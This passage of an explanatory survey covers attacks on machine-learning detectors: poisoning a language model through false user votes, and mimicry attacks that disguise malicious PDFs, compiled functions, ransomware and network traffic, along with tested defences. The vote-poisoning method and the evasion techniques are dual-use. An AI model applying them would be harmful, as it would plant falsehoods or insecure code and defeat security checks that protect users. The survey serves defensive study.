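An operator needs two confirmed poisons to start SAGE, so must already have discovered the attack. This makes SAGE better suited to cleaning up after an incident than to routine checks. It also assumes that the poisons resemble one another. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though somewhat less effective. They did not test this, or what happens if the expert wrongly certifies a poisoned image as clean.

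### Votes on the answers of language models

Companies that offer language models also collect labels from strangers. Many let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they may later train the model on these votes. One method first trains a reward model, which is in effect a classifier of answers. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For two answers to the same prompt, a common form of reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

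1 ÷ (1 + e^(second score − first score)).

The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. False votes are a form of label flipping, but here they affect what the system writes as well as how it scores answers.

Suppose 27 users prefer a true answer and 3 prefer a false one. The scores that best fit these votes differ by ln(27 ÷ 3), or about 2.2, in favour of the true answer. An attacker needs 24 false votes to remove the difference. If nobody else has asked the question, there are no honest votes to offset, so a few false ones can determine which answer scores higher.

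In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers but cannot write the answers. The attacker can vote for a false claim only if the model produces it, so the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. If the model always chose the false statement, it would learn little from the votes, because training could hardly make that statement more likely.

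The experiments used no separate reward model. Most relied on a method called KTO, which trains the language model directly on positive and negative votes. It treats an answer's reward as the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which the attacker supplied 200:

| Attacker's aim | Chose the false or insecure option before | After | Effect on open-ended answers |
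|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 5% | 65% | None at this volume |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | None at this volume |
| Insecure program code | Not reported | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

For the first two aims, the model tended to choose the false claim over the alternative when given two statements, but did not repeat it when asked an open question, although 16 percent of open-ended answers contained false content when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings. Most users ask open questions, so the effect is much weaker than the multiple-choice figures alone would suggest. Insecure code was easier to induce, perhaps because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more likely.

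Ordinary votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes concern other subjects and so do not counteract the false ones. If they are right, the number of false votes on one subject matters more than their share of all votes. The model's results on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing would probably not reveal the attack.

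The effect was smaller with DPO, a related method that learns from pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, but they report false choices in 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and false content in 5 percent of open-ended answers. They tested no defences. An operator could limit how many votes on similar prompts it accepts from one account, or exclude votes on answers that the user had dictated in the prompt. Commercial services may also have safeguards that outside researchers cannot examine.

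## Laboratory attacks that imitate benign files and behaviour

The classifiers in the poisoning experiments failed because someone had tampered with their training data. A mimicry attack instead disguises the harmful input. The proofs about imitation do not establish how much an attacker can disguise an input before it stops doing harm. Researchers have studied this question particularly with malicious PDF documents, and more recently with compiled programs and ransomware.

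### Padding a harmful sequence with harmless steps

*Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) traces mimicry attacks in computer security to Wagner and Soto's 2002 work on intrusion detectors. Some of these detectors watch a program's system calls, its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. They learn which short sequences of calls occur when the program runs normally and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto's attack pads the harmful sequence with harmless calls until every part of it looks familiar.

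Suppose a detector checks each pair of consecutive calls. An attacker who has taken over a program wants it to read a private file and send the contents away, but the pair "read, send" never occurs in normal runs. The pairs "read, check the time" and "check the time, send" both do. If the attacker makes the program check the time in between, the detector finds only familiar pairs, and the file still leaves the computer. This works only because the program sometimes sends data in normal use. If it never did, any pair ending in "send" would raise an alarm, whatever calls the attacker inserted before it.

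Spammers use the same tactic on text when they add "good words" to a message. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, getting past the filter typically took 12 or 34 changed words, depending on the filter, and a reader can still understand an email's offer after that many changes. Files are harder to alter safely, since a careless change to a document or program may stop it from opening.

### PDFrate and its claim to resist mimicry

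A malicious PDF typically exploits a flaw in the software that displays it. In 2012, Smutz and Stavrou's *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* presented a detector that measures 202 properties of a document, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, rather than analysing the malicious code. The detector went online as PDFrate. Many malicious PDFs contain little besides the attack, so these properties usually differ from those of an ordinary document.

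PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree checks a document's features in sequence and classifies the document as malicious or benign. The document's score is the share of trees that classify it as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou trained PDFrate on 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious documents from a public collection called Contagio, then tested it on 100,000 documents, nearly all from a university's network traffic. With the threshold at 50 percent, it caught all 297 malicious documents and wrongly flagged 243 of the 99,703 benign ones.

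Smutz and Stavrou also considered an attacker who knows which features matter most. In the malicious documents, they replaced the values of the six most important features with random values typical of benign documents. The error rate rose from 0.14 percent to between 22 and 26 percent in two series of trials. Half of the documents were benign and unaltered, so these figures imply that about half of the malicious ones were classified as benign.

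As a defence, they made the same kind of change to some of the malicious training examples, so that the trees would rely less on those six features:

| Malicious training examples altered | Errors on original documents | Errors on disguised documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 26.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 9.19% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1.13% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 100% | 2.06% | 0.12% |

Altering 1 percent of the examples removed most of the errors with almost no downside. Smutz and Stavrou concluded that the classifier withstands mimicry even when the attacker knows the features, the classification method and the training data.

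The evidence was narrower than this conclusion because the test used the same attack that the defence had prepared the classifier for. Smutz and Stavrou also changed only the numbers recorded from the documents, not the documents themselves, and acknowledged that some of the resulting combinations might be illogical.

### An attack on the online service

Two years later, Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the PDFrate website with real files. They started from 100 malicious documents that were part of PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attack, PDFrate scored all but three of them as 100 percent malicious.

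Published descriptions covered 135 of PDFrate's 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of those 135. They could set 35 to almost any value, including the dates and the kinds of characters in the title and author fields. They could only increase the other 33, such as the number of pages, fonts or images. They changed the features by adding content that PDF readers ignore. A PDF reader uses an index to find the parts of a file it needs, but PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end, so it counted the added content too.

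For the mimicry attack, they picked 30 benign documents at random for each malicious one and made 30 versions of the malicious document, each imitating a different benign one. They scored the versions with a classifier on their own computer and uploaded only the one with the least malicious score, so they chose it without any feedback from the website.

In a second attack, Šrndić and Laskov used a program to adjust the malicious document's features step by step, rather than copying any single document. Each step moved in the direction that lowered the score from a support vector machine, which they had trained as a stand-in classifier. They needed a stand-in because the method requires a score that changes smoothly as the features change, and a random forest's score changes in jumps. The program also favoured combinations of values that were common among benign documents, so that the result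 would not end up in a region where no real document lies.

They repeated the attacks with different assumptions about what the attacker knows. An attacker without PDFrate's training data had to use a substitute collection, with malicious files from the scanning service VirusTotal and benign ones from web searches. These were the median scores that PDFrate gave the disguised files:

| What the attacker knows | Imitating one benign document | Following the stand-in classifier |
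|---|---|---|
| Features | 42% | 34% |
| Features and type of classifier | 37% | not tested |
| Features and training data | between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| All three | 28% | not tested |

In every version except the top-left one, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50 percent. Knowing the features was enough to achieve most of the effect. An attacker who also knew the training data and the type of classifier could lower the median only from 34 to 28 percent.

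Having the real training data did help the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. With the substitute collection, the attacker's own copy of the random forest gave the disguised files a median score of 18 percent, but PDFrate gave the same files 37 percent. With the real training data, the medians were 29 percent from the copy and 28 percent from PDFrate. An attacker without that data may therefore be overconfident about a disguise.

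Scores of around 30 percent are still well above zero, so an operator could catch many of these files by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more false positives. Šrndić and Laskov compared the disguised files with 1,051 benign documents and found that detection was far worse than before at false positive rates below 0.5 percent. They put the false positive rate for the best-informed mimicry attack at 7 percent, about 30 times the rate in Smutz and Stavrou's test on university traffic.

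PDFrate was an unusually easy target because its developers had published most of its features and the version under attack was never retrained. Šrndić and Laskov chose it partly for these reasons and noted that better-known malware detectors use features that are secret or much harder to control. Their result refutes the claim that PDFrate resisted mimicry, but it does not show how often attacks on other detectors would succeed.

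### From feature values to a working file

An attack on paper treats the features as a list of numbers that the attacker can set independently. In a real file, many of them depend on one another. If an attacker lengthens the author's name, the file also grows, and every feature that records a relative position in the file shifts slightly. Šrndić and Laskov's program worked out the ideal values first and then built a file that came as close to them as possible. One of their files shows how far apart the two can be:

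| Feature | Original file | Value the attack called for | Value in the finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Characters in the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| JavaScript markers | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The attack called for a negative file size, which is impossible. It also called for an author's name with a total length of zero but containing 11 characters (two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five others). The number of JavaScript markers stayed at three because the method could add content but not remove any. The number of fonts, which is easy to raise, matched the target exactly.

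Šrndić and Laskov also rebuilt Smutz and Stavrou's attack, using the ten most important features instead of six. When they changed only the feature values, the classifier's accuracy fell much as Smutz and Stavrou had reported. When they made actual files, the attack had little effect, because they could directly alter only five of the ten features and changing each one also changed others. Testing with feature values alone had therefore overstated this attack's effect, and it had not revealed a more effective attack.

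A disguised file must also still work as an attack. Šrndić and Laskov left the original contents in place and confirmed that two PDF readers, Adobe Reader and Evince, behaved as before. They also submitted every malicious file to Wepawet, an online analysis service, before and after the change, and found that every exploit still worked. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, consider Wepawet a weak check because it detects malicious code without confirming that the code runs in a PDF reader. This matters less for an attack that only adds content PDF readers skip than for one that rearranges the document.

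Xu and colleagues also point out that the attack exploited a flaw in how PDFrate extracted features. A version that read documents the way PDF software does would not have counted the hidden material. Šrndić and Laskov conceded that anyone who knew where to look could easily spot their changes. They thought an attacker could hide the changes by rewriting the visible parts of the file instead, although this might break the exploit.

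### A defence that stops only the attack it expects

Šrndić and Laskov then tested Smutz and Stavrou's defence on their own copy of the classifier. When they altered some of the malicious training examples as Smutz and Stavrou had proposed, the classifier again resisted the attack that the defence was designed to stop. But against the new mimicry attack, its detection accuracy fell below 10 percent. When they trained the classifier with examples of the mimicry attack instead, it could detect that attack too.

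The defence therefore depends on correctly guessing what the attacker will do. An operator can collect examples of past attacks and retrain on them, but an adaptive attacker will choose a different attack. Smutz and Stavrou's error rate of 1.13 percent applies to an attacker who does not respond to the defence.

### Hiding malicious code in a benign document

An attacker can also start with an ordinary document and insert the malicious code. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto described this approach, called reverse mimicry, in 2013. The attacker doesn't have to imitate fonts, pages and author details, because the document already has them. The inserted code changes some of the features, so the attacker has to keep it small and inconspicuous.

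According to Šrndić and Laskov, reverse mimicry was effective against PDFrate in a small experiment. Xu and colleagues say its main limitation is that the attacker has to craft each file by hand and can use only malware with a simple payload. An ordinary mimicry attack avoids this problem because it starts from malware that already works, however complicated.

### Breeding a disguise by trial and error

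Xu and colleagues automated most of the manual work with EvadeML, which searches for disguises by imitating evolution. A program makes 48 copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces parts of them, using parts from three benign documents. It checks which copies still carry out the attack, runs them through the classifier to get scores, and makes further changes to the most promising ones. The search stops when a working copy passes as benign, or after 20 rounds. The attacker needs to know roughly what kind of features the classifier uses, but doesn't need details of the classifier itself.

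Random changes break many of the copies, so the attack needs a reliable way to check which ones still work. Xu and colleagues opened each copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with an old version of Adobe Reader, and recorded which internet addresses it tried to contact. They counted a copy as working only if it made the same requests as the original. The sandbox had no internet connection and supplied dummy replies, but a request to download more malware still showed that the malicious code had run.

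They attacked a reconstruction of PDFrate, which Šrndić and Laskov built from the 135 published features, and a second classifier called Hidost. Hidost checks for the presence of 6,087 structural paths, which record how the objects in a document are nested. Its developers designed it to resist evasion and reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could think of raised the number of missed files from only 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

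| | Reconstructed PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files successfully disguised | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Working disguises found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per file on one desktop computer | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Files whose disguises also fooled the other classifier | 2 | 388 |

The 500 files were selected from 10,980. Most of the others dropped out because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, which has little bearing on how easy they would be to disguise. In the last step of the selection, the reconstructed PDFrate recognised 1,378 of the 1,384 files that still worked after the program had taken them apart and reassembled them, but Hidost recognised only 502. Hidost therefore missed nearly two thirds of these files before the search for disguises began.

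For 155 files, inserting pages from a benign document in a single step was enough to evade the reconstructed PDFrate. In one example, the inserted pages raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and the file size from about 36,000 to 504,000 bytes, and the score fell from 99.8 to 43 percent. Malicious PDFs seldom contain fonts because their authors have no reason to write any text, and the classifier had learned to treat a lack of fonts as a sign of malware. The files that were hardest to disguise needed hundreds of changes.

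About three quarters of the disguises that fooled Hidost (2,098 of 2,859) involved removing at least one of the features it checks for. Earlier studies had often assumed that an attacker could only add material, because removing any might break the exploit. Even some features related to JavaScript, which carries the exploit in many malicious PDFs, could be removed.

The search relied on unlimited submissions, an exact score for each file, and a classifier that was never retrained. By contrast, Lowd and Meek's spammer learned only whether a message got through. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method might fail without accurate scores. However, an attacker may be able to practise on a different classifier. Disguises developed against Hidost also worked against PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, because changes to a document's structure also affect the counts that PDFrate uses. Disguises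 developed against PDFrate worked against Hidost for only two files, because adding pages and fonts barely changes the structural paths that Hidost checks.

### Imitating one chosen function without any test queries

An attacker who cannot query the classifier has to rely on making a file resemble a benign one. In May 2026, Sauger and colleagues presented Kelpie, a program that disguises one piece of software as another without querying the classifier or knowing how it works.

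Kelpie attacks binary function classifiers, which compare functions, the sections of a program that each perform one task, after a compiler has translated them into machine instructions. Security teams can use these classifiers to find a known vulnerability or known malware inside a larger program, even if someone compiled it with different settings. The attacker chooses a harmless function to imitate. Kelpie first gives the harmful function the same overall structure by adding branches and loops that never run. It then adds instructions that don't affect the result, so that each part also has a similar mix of instructions.

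Sauger and colleagues took 1,730 functions from 13 popular open-source projects, used half as models and half as functions to disguise, and produced about 10,000 combinations. They tested these on eight classifiers. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier matched the disguised function with its model and no longer matched it with the original. This never happened with undisguised functions. The table also shows the success rate of each stage on its own:

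| Classifier | Structure only | Instructions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeek | 16% | 12% | 74% |
| Asm2vec | 7% | 36% | 55% |
| GMN | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| jTrans | 17% | 8% | 36% |
| Trex | 2% | 13% | 34% |
| CLAP | 24% | 21% | 32% |
| GGSNN | 38% | 19% | 32% |
| HermesSim | 1% | 16% | 25% |

For seven of the eight classifiers, the two stages together worked better than either one alone. GGSNN, which mainly examines a function's structure, was slightly easier to fool when Kelpie imitated only the structure. HermesSim, the most resistant, also tracks how data moves through a function, and extra instructions apparently disguise that movement less well.

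Sauger and colleagues did not get the same effect from a general-purpose obfuscation tool, which programmers use to make code hard to analyse. The tool made functions harder to recognise, but the classifiers almost never mistook them for a particular other function.

In another test, the classifiers had to pick the ten most similar functions from a collection. HermesSim listed the original function 82 percent of the time when it had only been compiled with different settings, and 15 percent of the time after Kelpie had disguised it. For Asm2vec, the figures were 39 and 49 percent, so Kelpie hid the original less well than a change of settings did. But Asm2vec still listed the harmless function Kelpie had imitated for 92 percent of the disguised functions.

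Sauger and colleagues also disguised 60 functions with known security flaws as their own repaired versions. If this deceives a classifier, a company may believe that it has installed a fix when the flaw is still there. The disguise succeeded between 24 and 35 percent of the time against the eight classifiers, and 26 percent of the time against VulSeeker, a tool built to find vulnerable functions. Some of the eight were poor at this task even without the disguise. Zeek and Trex gave the right answer for only 62 and 64 percent of the undisguised pairs, so their failures are weaker evidence of Kelpie's effectiveness than those of VulSeeker, which made no mistakes on those pairs.

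Kelpie requires the source code of both functions, and the harmless one must be complex enough to hold the structure of the harmful one. The attacker must also get the disguised function into a program that others will use. This fits a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software before it reaches its users, better than an ordinary malicious download.

Sauger and colleagues argue that the way Kelpie builds a disguised function guarantees that it behaves like the original. The added branches never run, and Kelpie inserts instructions into the working code only where they overwrite nothing the function still needs. This argument depends on Kelpie's analysis being correct, whereas Xu and colleagues observed the malicious behaviour directly in a sandbox. The functions in the Kelpie experiments also made no system calls, which most malware needs to do any damage.

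### Imitating benign behaviour while the program runs

Detectors that watch a program run are harder to fool by imitation, because the attacker cannot simply add material that never takes effect. *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples* (Hirano and Kobayashi, 2025) studies ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

The detector runs beneath the operating system, where ransomware cannot easily interfere with it, and records how a program uses the disk and memory. Every second it takes 23 measurements, such as the amount of data written and how random that data looks. It judges the program on the first 30 seconds, or 690 values. Files encrypted by ransomware look random, as does the output of legitimate encryption and compression programs. The benign examples include both kinds of program, so the detector cannot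 simply flag every program that writes random-looking data.

An attacker can easily calculate which of the 690 values would have to change, but it is much harder to write a program that produces the new values when it runs. Hirano and Kobayashi describe the attacker's task as a search for source code that evades the detector while losing as little functionality and speed as possible. They assume the attacker knows the features and can query the detector often enough to build a good copy of it.

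To test this, the researchers modified the leaked source code of the Conti ransomware to vary how quickly and how thoroughly it encrypts files. They used 24 combinations of settings to stand in for 24 versions of the program. Every version actually encrypts files, so the experiment does not depend on invented feature values. However, ransomware that imitates benign behaviour by working more slowly or encrypting less of each file also does less damage in the same time.

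The measurements also depend on the victim's computer. On the test machine, which could run eight threads (parallel streams of work) at once, Conti encrypted fewer files when it used more than three threads. Hirano and Kobayashi expect a different pattern on a powerful file server. They tested only one type of computer, so an attacker could not assume that settings that look harmless on it would look harmless on others, and would need ransomware that adjusts to each machine.

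## Defences tested against imitation

Training PDFrate on altered examples protected it only against the alteration its developers anticipated. A convincing test of a defence therefore needs an attacker who adapts to it. The test also needs to confirm that the disguised inputs still do harm, since harmless inputs don't need to be blocked, and to measure the false positive rate, since a detector that flagged every input would catch every attack.

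### Treating a split vote as a warning

With the threshold at 50 percent, a document that 490 of PDFrate's 1,000 decision trees classify as malicious counts as benign, just like one with no votes against it. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, proposed treating a divided vote as a sign that the classifier cannot judge the document. They measure the trees' agreement as

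agreement = 2 × |share of votes for "malicious" − 0.5|.

Agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0 for an even split, and 0.6 for a vote of 80 to 20. If agreement is below 0.5, which means a score between 25 and 75 percent, the classifier returns "uncertain".

An ensemble of decision trees can expose imitation because its trees rely on different features. An attacker who copies benign values for some features gets benign votes from the trees that use them, but other trees still vote "malicious". To get a low score, the attacker has to imitate benign documents in more respects.

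Smutz and Stavrou repeated Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attacks on the PDFrate website, with 100 malicious files for each version:

| What the attacker knows | Passed as benign, 50% threshold | Passed as benign, with "uncertain" | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 | 96 |
| Features and type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 |

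Even the best-informed attacker got only a third of the files through, but this attacker did not know about the defence. The attack program chose the lowest-scoring version of each file, whether or not its score was below 25 percent. An adaptive attacker could try more versions, or run a search like EvadeML until the score fell below that limit. Smutz and Stavrou tested neither, though they acknowledge that closer imitation can still succeed. They suggest hiding exact scores from users, which would make such a search harder.

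The defence also depends on the underlying classifier. In reverse mimicry, where the attacker hides malicious code in a benign document, 200 of 300 files passed as benign despite the "uncertain" category. A newer version of PDFrate, trained on over 100,000 documents instead of 10,000, classified 81 as benign. All 81 contained a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed section that PDFrate did not open. The trees agreed in classifying these files as benign because the attack was hidden from all of them. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF and submitted it separately, the two versions gave it scores of 97.6 and 100 percent.

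### The cost of undecided files

Smutz and Stavrou measured how often the vote splits on ordinary files, using 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious documents uploaded to VirusTotal over a year. With the newer classifier, the false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.08 percent, and the share of malicious files that passed as benign fell from 3.57 to 1.58 percent. In exchange, the classifier left 3.68 percent of all files undecided. The ordinary threshold would have misclassified about a third of these and classified the rest correctly.

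Someone still has to examine the undecided files. Blocking them instead would give the newer classifier a false positive rate of 2.75 percent (165 of the 6,000 benign documents). The older classifier, which was tested against the attacks in the table above, left 18.9 percent of files undecided. Blocking those would raise its false positive rate from 1.4 to 6 percent.

An operator can narrow the uncertain range to reduce this work. Smutz and Stavrou tested several ranges on the newer classifier, using disguised files that the attacker had prepared with full knowledge of the older one:

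| Scores treated as uncertain | VirusTotal files left undecided | Disguised files that passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84% |
| 45–55% | 0.5% | 69% |
| 40–60% | 0.9% | 31% |
| 35–65% | 1.9% | 12% |
| 25–75% | 3.7% | 7% |
| 10–90% | 22.6% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from a fairly narrow range because the disguised files' scores cluster near the middle. An attacker who aimed for lower scores would remove that advantage.

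The method needs a classifier with many parts that can disagree. Smutz and Stavrou built one from 100 support vector machines and tested it on Šrndić and Laskov's other attack, which follows the score of a single machine of this type. Giving each machine a random part of the training data did not help at all. Giving each a random part of the features did, but only within a narrow range:

| Share of features per machine | Benign documents recognised | Disguised files flagged or left undecided, in two versions of the attack |
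|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 100 | 100 and 99 of 100 |
| 10% | 93 of 100 | 99 and 92 of 100 |
| 12.5% | 94 of 100 | 5 and 1 of 100 |

An operator could hardly tell from the benign documents that 12.5 percent is a bad choice. Finding out would require testing the classifier on disguised files, and the right setting may differ from one attack to another.

### Features an attack cannot do without

Some features are hard to fake because the attack depends on them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. They find such features by experiment:

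1. Take a working malicious PDF, delete one of the objects it consists of, and open the rebuilt file in a sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the attack did not need that object, and the corresponding feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a benign document and test again. Discard the feature if the file still behaves maliciously.
3. Repeat this with other malicious files and combine the results. Discard a feature if the files that could do without it outnumber those that needed it by at least three to one.

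Tong and colleagues applied this to the version of Hidost that checks for 6,087 structural paths, and only eight features remained. Four concern JavaScript, and the others include the entry that triggers an action when someone opens the document. The list of pages also remained, although every ordinary document has one.

A conserved feature therefore need not distinguish malicious files from benign ones. Some features that do distinguish them aren't conserved. A missing author's name, for example, may be good evidence of malware, but only because attackers don't bother to supply one. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to select the eight most useful features, only three were conserved.

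A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11 percent of ordinary malicious documents at a false positive rate of 4 percent. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to improve retraining.

### Retraining on disguised files

In this kind of retraining, the operator attacks the classifier, adds the successful disguises to the training data with the label "malicious", and trains again. The operator repeats this until the attack produces no new successful disguises or a set number of rounds has passed. Tong and colleagues compared three ways of producing the disguises.

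The first uses EvadeML to make real files, which requires a sandbox test for each candidate. It started from 40 malicious documents and took ten rounds to harden the larger version of Hidost.

The second calculates feature values without making any files. Starting from a malicious document's features, a program looks for values that minimise

classifier's score + λ × squared change in the features.

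A high score means "malicious", and λ sets the penalty for each change. For yes-or-no features, the squared change is the number of features changed. Changing features directly is much easier than making real files, but the program may remove a feature that the attack needs. The third method does the same calculation but holds the conserved features fixed.

Tong and colleagues then ran EvadeML against each retrained classifier, using 100 malicious files that had played no part in the retraining. The table shows the share of files it failed to disguise:

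| Classifier | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on calculated disguises | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 6,087 features | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, 961 features | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues had reported that EvadeML disguised every file it tried against the larger version of Hidost, which would make the first figure zero. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to a since-corrected error in EvadeML's feature extraction.

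In one version of PDFrate, each of the 135 published features records only whether a value is zero. To the researchers' surprise, this change alone stopped EvadeML, perhaps because inserting 70 fonts no longer helps an attacker more than inserting one.

This is a stronger test than the one for split votes because EvadeML could adapt its disguises to the retrained classifier's scores, and the sandbox confirmed that the files still behaved maliciously. The effect on false positives is less clear because Tong and colleagues report ROC curves, not a rate at one threshold. With conserved features fixed, the AUC was above 0.999 for the larger version of Hidost and about 0.998 for the smaller one. Both detected somewhat fewer malicious files at very low false positive rates, which matter most to an operator who scans mainly benign documents. Retraining on EvadeML's files caused almost no such drop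 in detection.

### Attacks the classifiers had not seen

Against EvadeML, retraining on EvadeML's own files worked about as well as the alternatives or better. Against other attacks it often failed.

The MalGAN attack trains a neural network to add features until a detector classifies the result as benign. Most classifiers retrained on EvadeML's files detected none of MalGAN's altered samples, while those retrained with conserved features held fixed detected all of them. Tong and colleagues tested the classifiers only on feature values and did not turn MalGAN's output into PDF files, but they argue that an attacker could because the attack only adds features.

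They tested reverse mimicry with 376 real files that still showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox. Most classifiers retrained on EvadeML's files failed this test too. Those retrained with conserved features fixed did better but also missed some files. The attackers had placed JavaScript on structural paths that Hidost does not check, so the features the attack depended on never appeared in the classifier's data.

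Tong and colleagues also designed an attack specifically to hide conserved features from PDFrate. The PDF format allows a file to spell a name in numerical codes instead of letters. A PDF reader decodes the name "JavaScript" and runs the code, but PDFrate searches for the literal word and doesn't find it. The classifiers responded very differently:

| PDFrate classifier | Disguised files detected |
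|---|---|
| Conserved features only | 0% |
| Numerical features, retrained on EvadeML's files | 30% |
| Yes-or-no features, retrained with conserved features fixed | 98% |

The last classifier evidently did not depend on the conserved features alone. A likely explanation is that retraining on EvadeML's files teaches a classifier to recognise the disguises that program tends to find, while the calculation covers a wider range of combinations. Tong and colleagues call it surprising that the defence worked even after an attack had hidden the conserved features. The attack was not fully adaptive, since they designed it to hide certain features rather than to defeat the whole retrained classifier.

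The method has so far worked only for yes-or-no features. It also needs a sandbox that can reliably detect whether an attack still works, and a set of malicious files that covers the attacks in use. About half of the conserved features in these experiments concern JavaScript, which 14 percent of the malicious test documents did not use. Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a link or an attachment might be a conserved feature for spam filters, but they did not test this.

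### Comparing users and services on a network

Unlike a PDF classifier, which judges one file at a time, a network detector can compare many connections. *IDSMorph*, a system described by Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), monitors traffic between users' devices and services such as websites. It records the size, timing and direction of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and which device contacts which service, but ignores the content.

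IDSMorph groups similar behaviour and treats the centre of the largest group as normal. It makes four kinds of comparison:

- a connection with other connections to the same service
- a connection with those to similar services on other servers
- a device's visits to one service with other devices' visits to it
- a device's activity across all services with that of other devices

It flags a connection if any of these comparisons shows too large a difference. An attacker therefore has to imitate both individual connections and the habits of the people who normally make them.

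Fu and colleagues measured results with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. When the attacker knew the normal traffic patterns in full and shaped malicious connections to match them, IDSMorph's score fell by less than 2 points. When the attacker also reproduced the observed interactions of legitimate users, the score fell by less than 3 points. In a related test with encrypted, randomised and imitated traffic, the other detectors' scores fell by more than 66 points.

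Fu and colleagues caution that the result for interactions applies only to the imitation they implemented. Their simulated communications still differed from the multi-step behaviour of real users, and an attacker who also copied users' behaviour across services might remove the remaining evidence. Fu and colleagues do not describe an attacker who knew the detector as well as normal traffic and designed traffic around the four comparisons. They also report no check that the disguised traffic still achieved its purpose.

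The system is also vulnerable to poisoning. It treats the largest group as normal, so an attacker who generates most of the traffic to a little-used service can make malicious behaviour the norm there. The comparison with similar services may reveal this, unless the attacker dominates those too. Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices, and list sustained poisoning as an unsolved problem.

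Fu and colleagues do not give a separate false positive rate for the imitation tests. In a month-long trial on a research organisation's network, a red team (testers acting as attackers) chose its own methods and timing. IDSMorph found all the recorded attacks with a precision of 99.99 percent. Malicious traffic made up less than 0.0005 percent of 2.268 billion records, or at most about 11,000. If accurate, these figures imply about one false alarm in the month. Such a low number needs independent confirmation, especially since Fu and colleagues note that they cannot be sure all the other traffic was benign.

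The results also depend on the similarity threshold IDSMorph uses to group connections into services. The F1 score was 99.9 at a threshold of 0.9, but 96.0 at 0.95 and 91.0 at 0.8. A poor threshold can therefore lower the score more than either imitation attack, and an operator on a new network may have no labelled attacks to help choose a good one.

### Fake events in a computer's log

Large language models can also combine evidence. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, built SHIELD, which looks for intrusions in a computer's log of events, such as a program opening a file or contacting an internet address. A smaller model first identifies periods of unusual activity. SHIELD then collects the suspicious events and related ones, adds a description of the computer's normal activity, and asks a language model to explain what happened and list the programs, files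 and addresses involved in an attack.

Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD with a mimicry attack that other researchers had developed against detectors based on graphs of such events. The attack inserts fake events around malicious programs and files so that their connections resemble those of benign ones. The test log came from an exercise in which a red team attacked a computer network. It contained 812,508 items, 47 of them malicious:

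| Fake events added | Malicious items found | Malicious items missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 32 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 14 | 33 | 3 |

The fake events changed SHIELD's results little, and its false positive rate remained below 0.001 percent. But SHIELD had already missed two thirds of the malicious items before the attack, so it had fewer detections to lose, which makes the small drop weaker evidence of robustness. Two older systems, Flash and MAGIC, found 43 and 46 of the 47 malicious items in the original log, but with more than 17,000 and 79,000 false positives. For an analyst who has to follow up every alarm, SHIELD's 15 correct results may well be more useful, especially if they lead to the rest of the attack.

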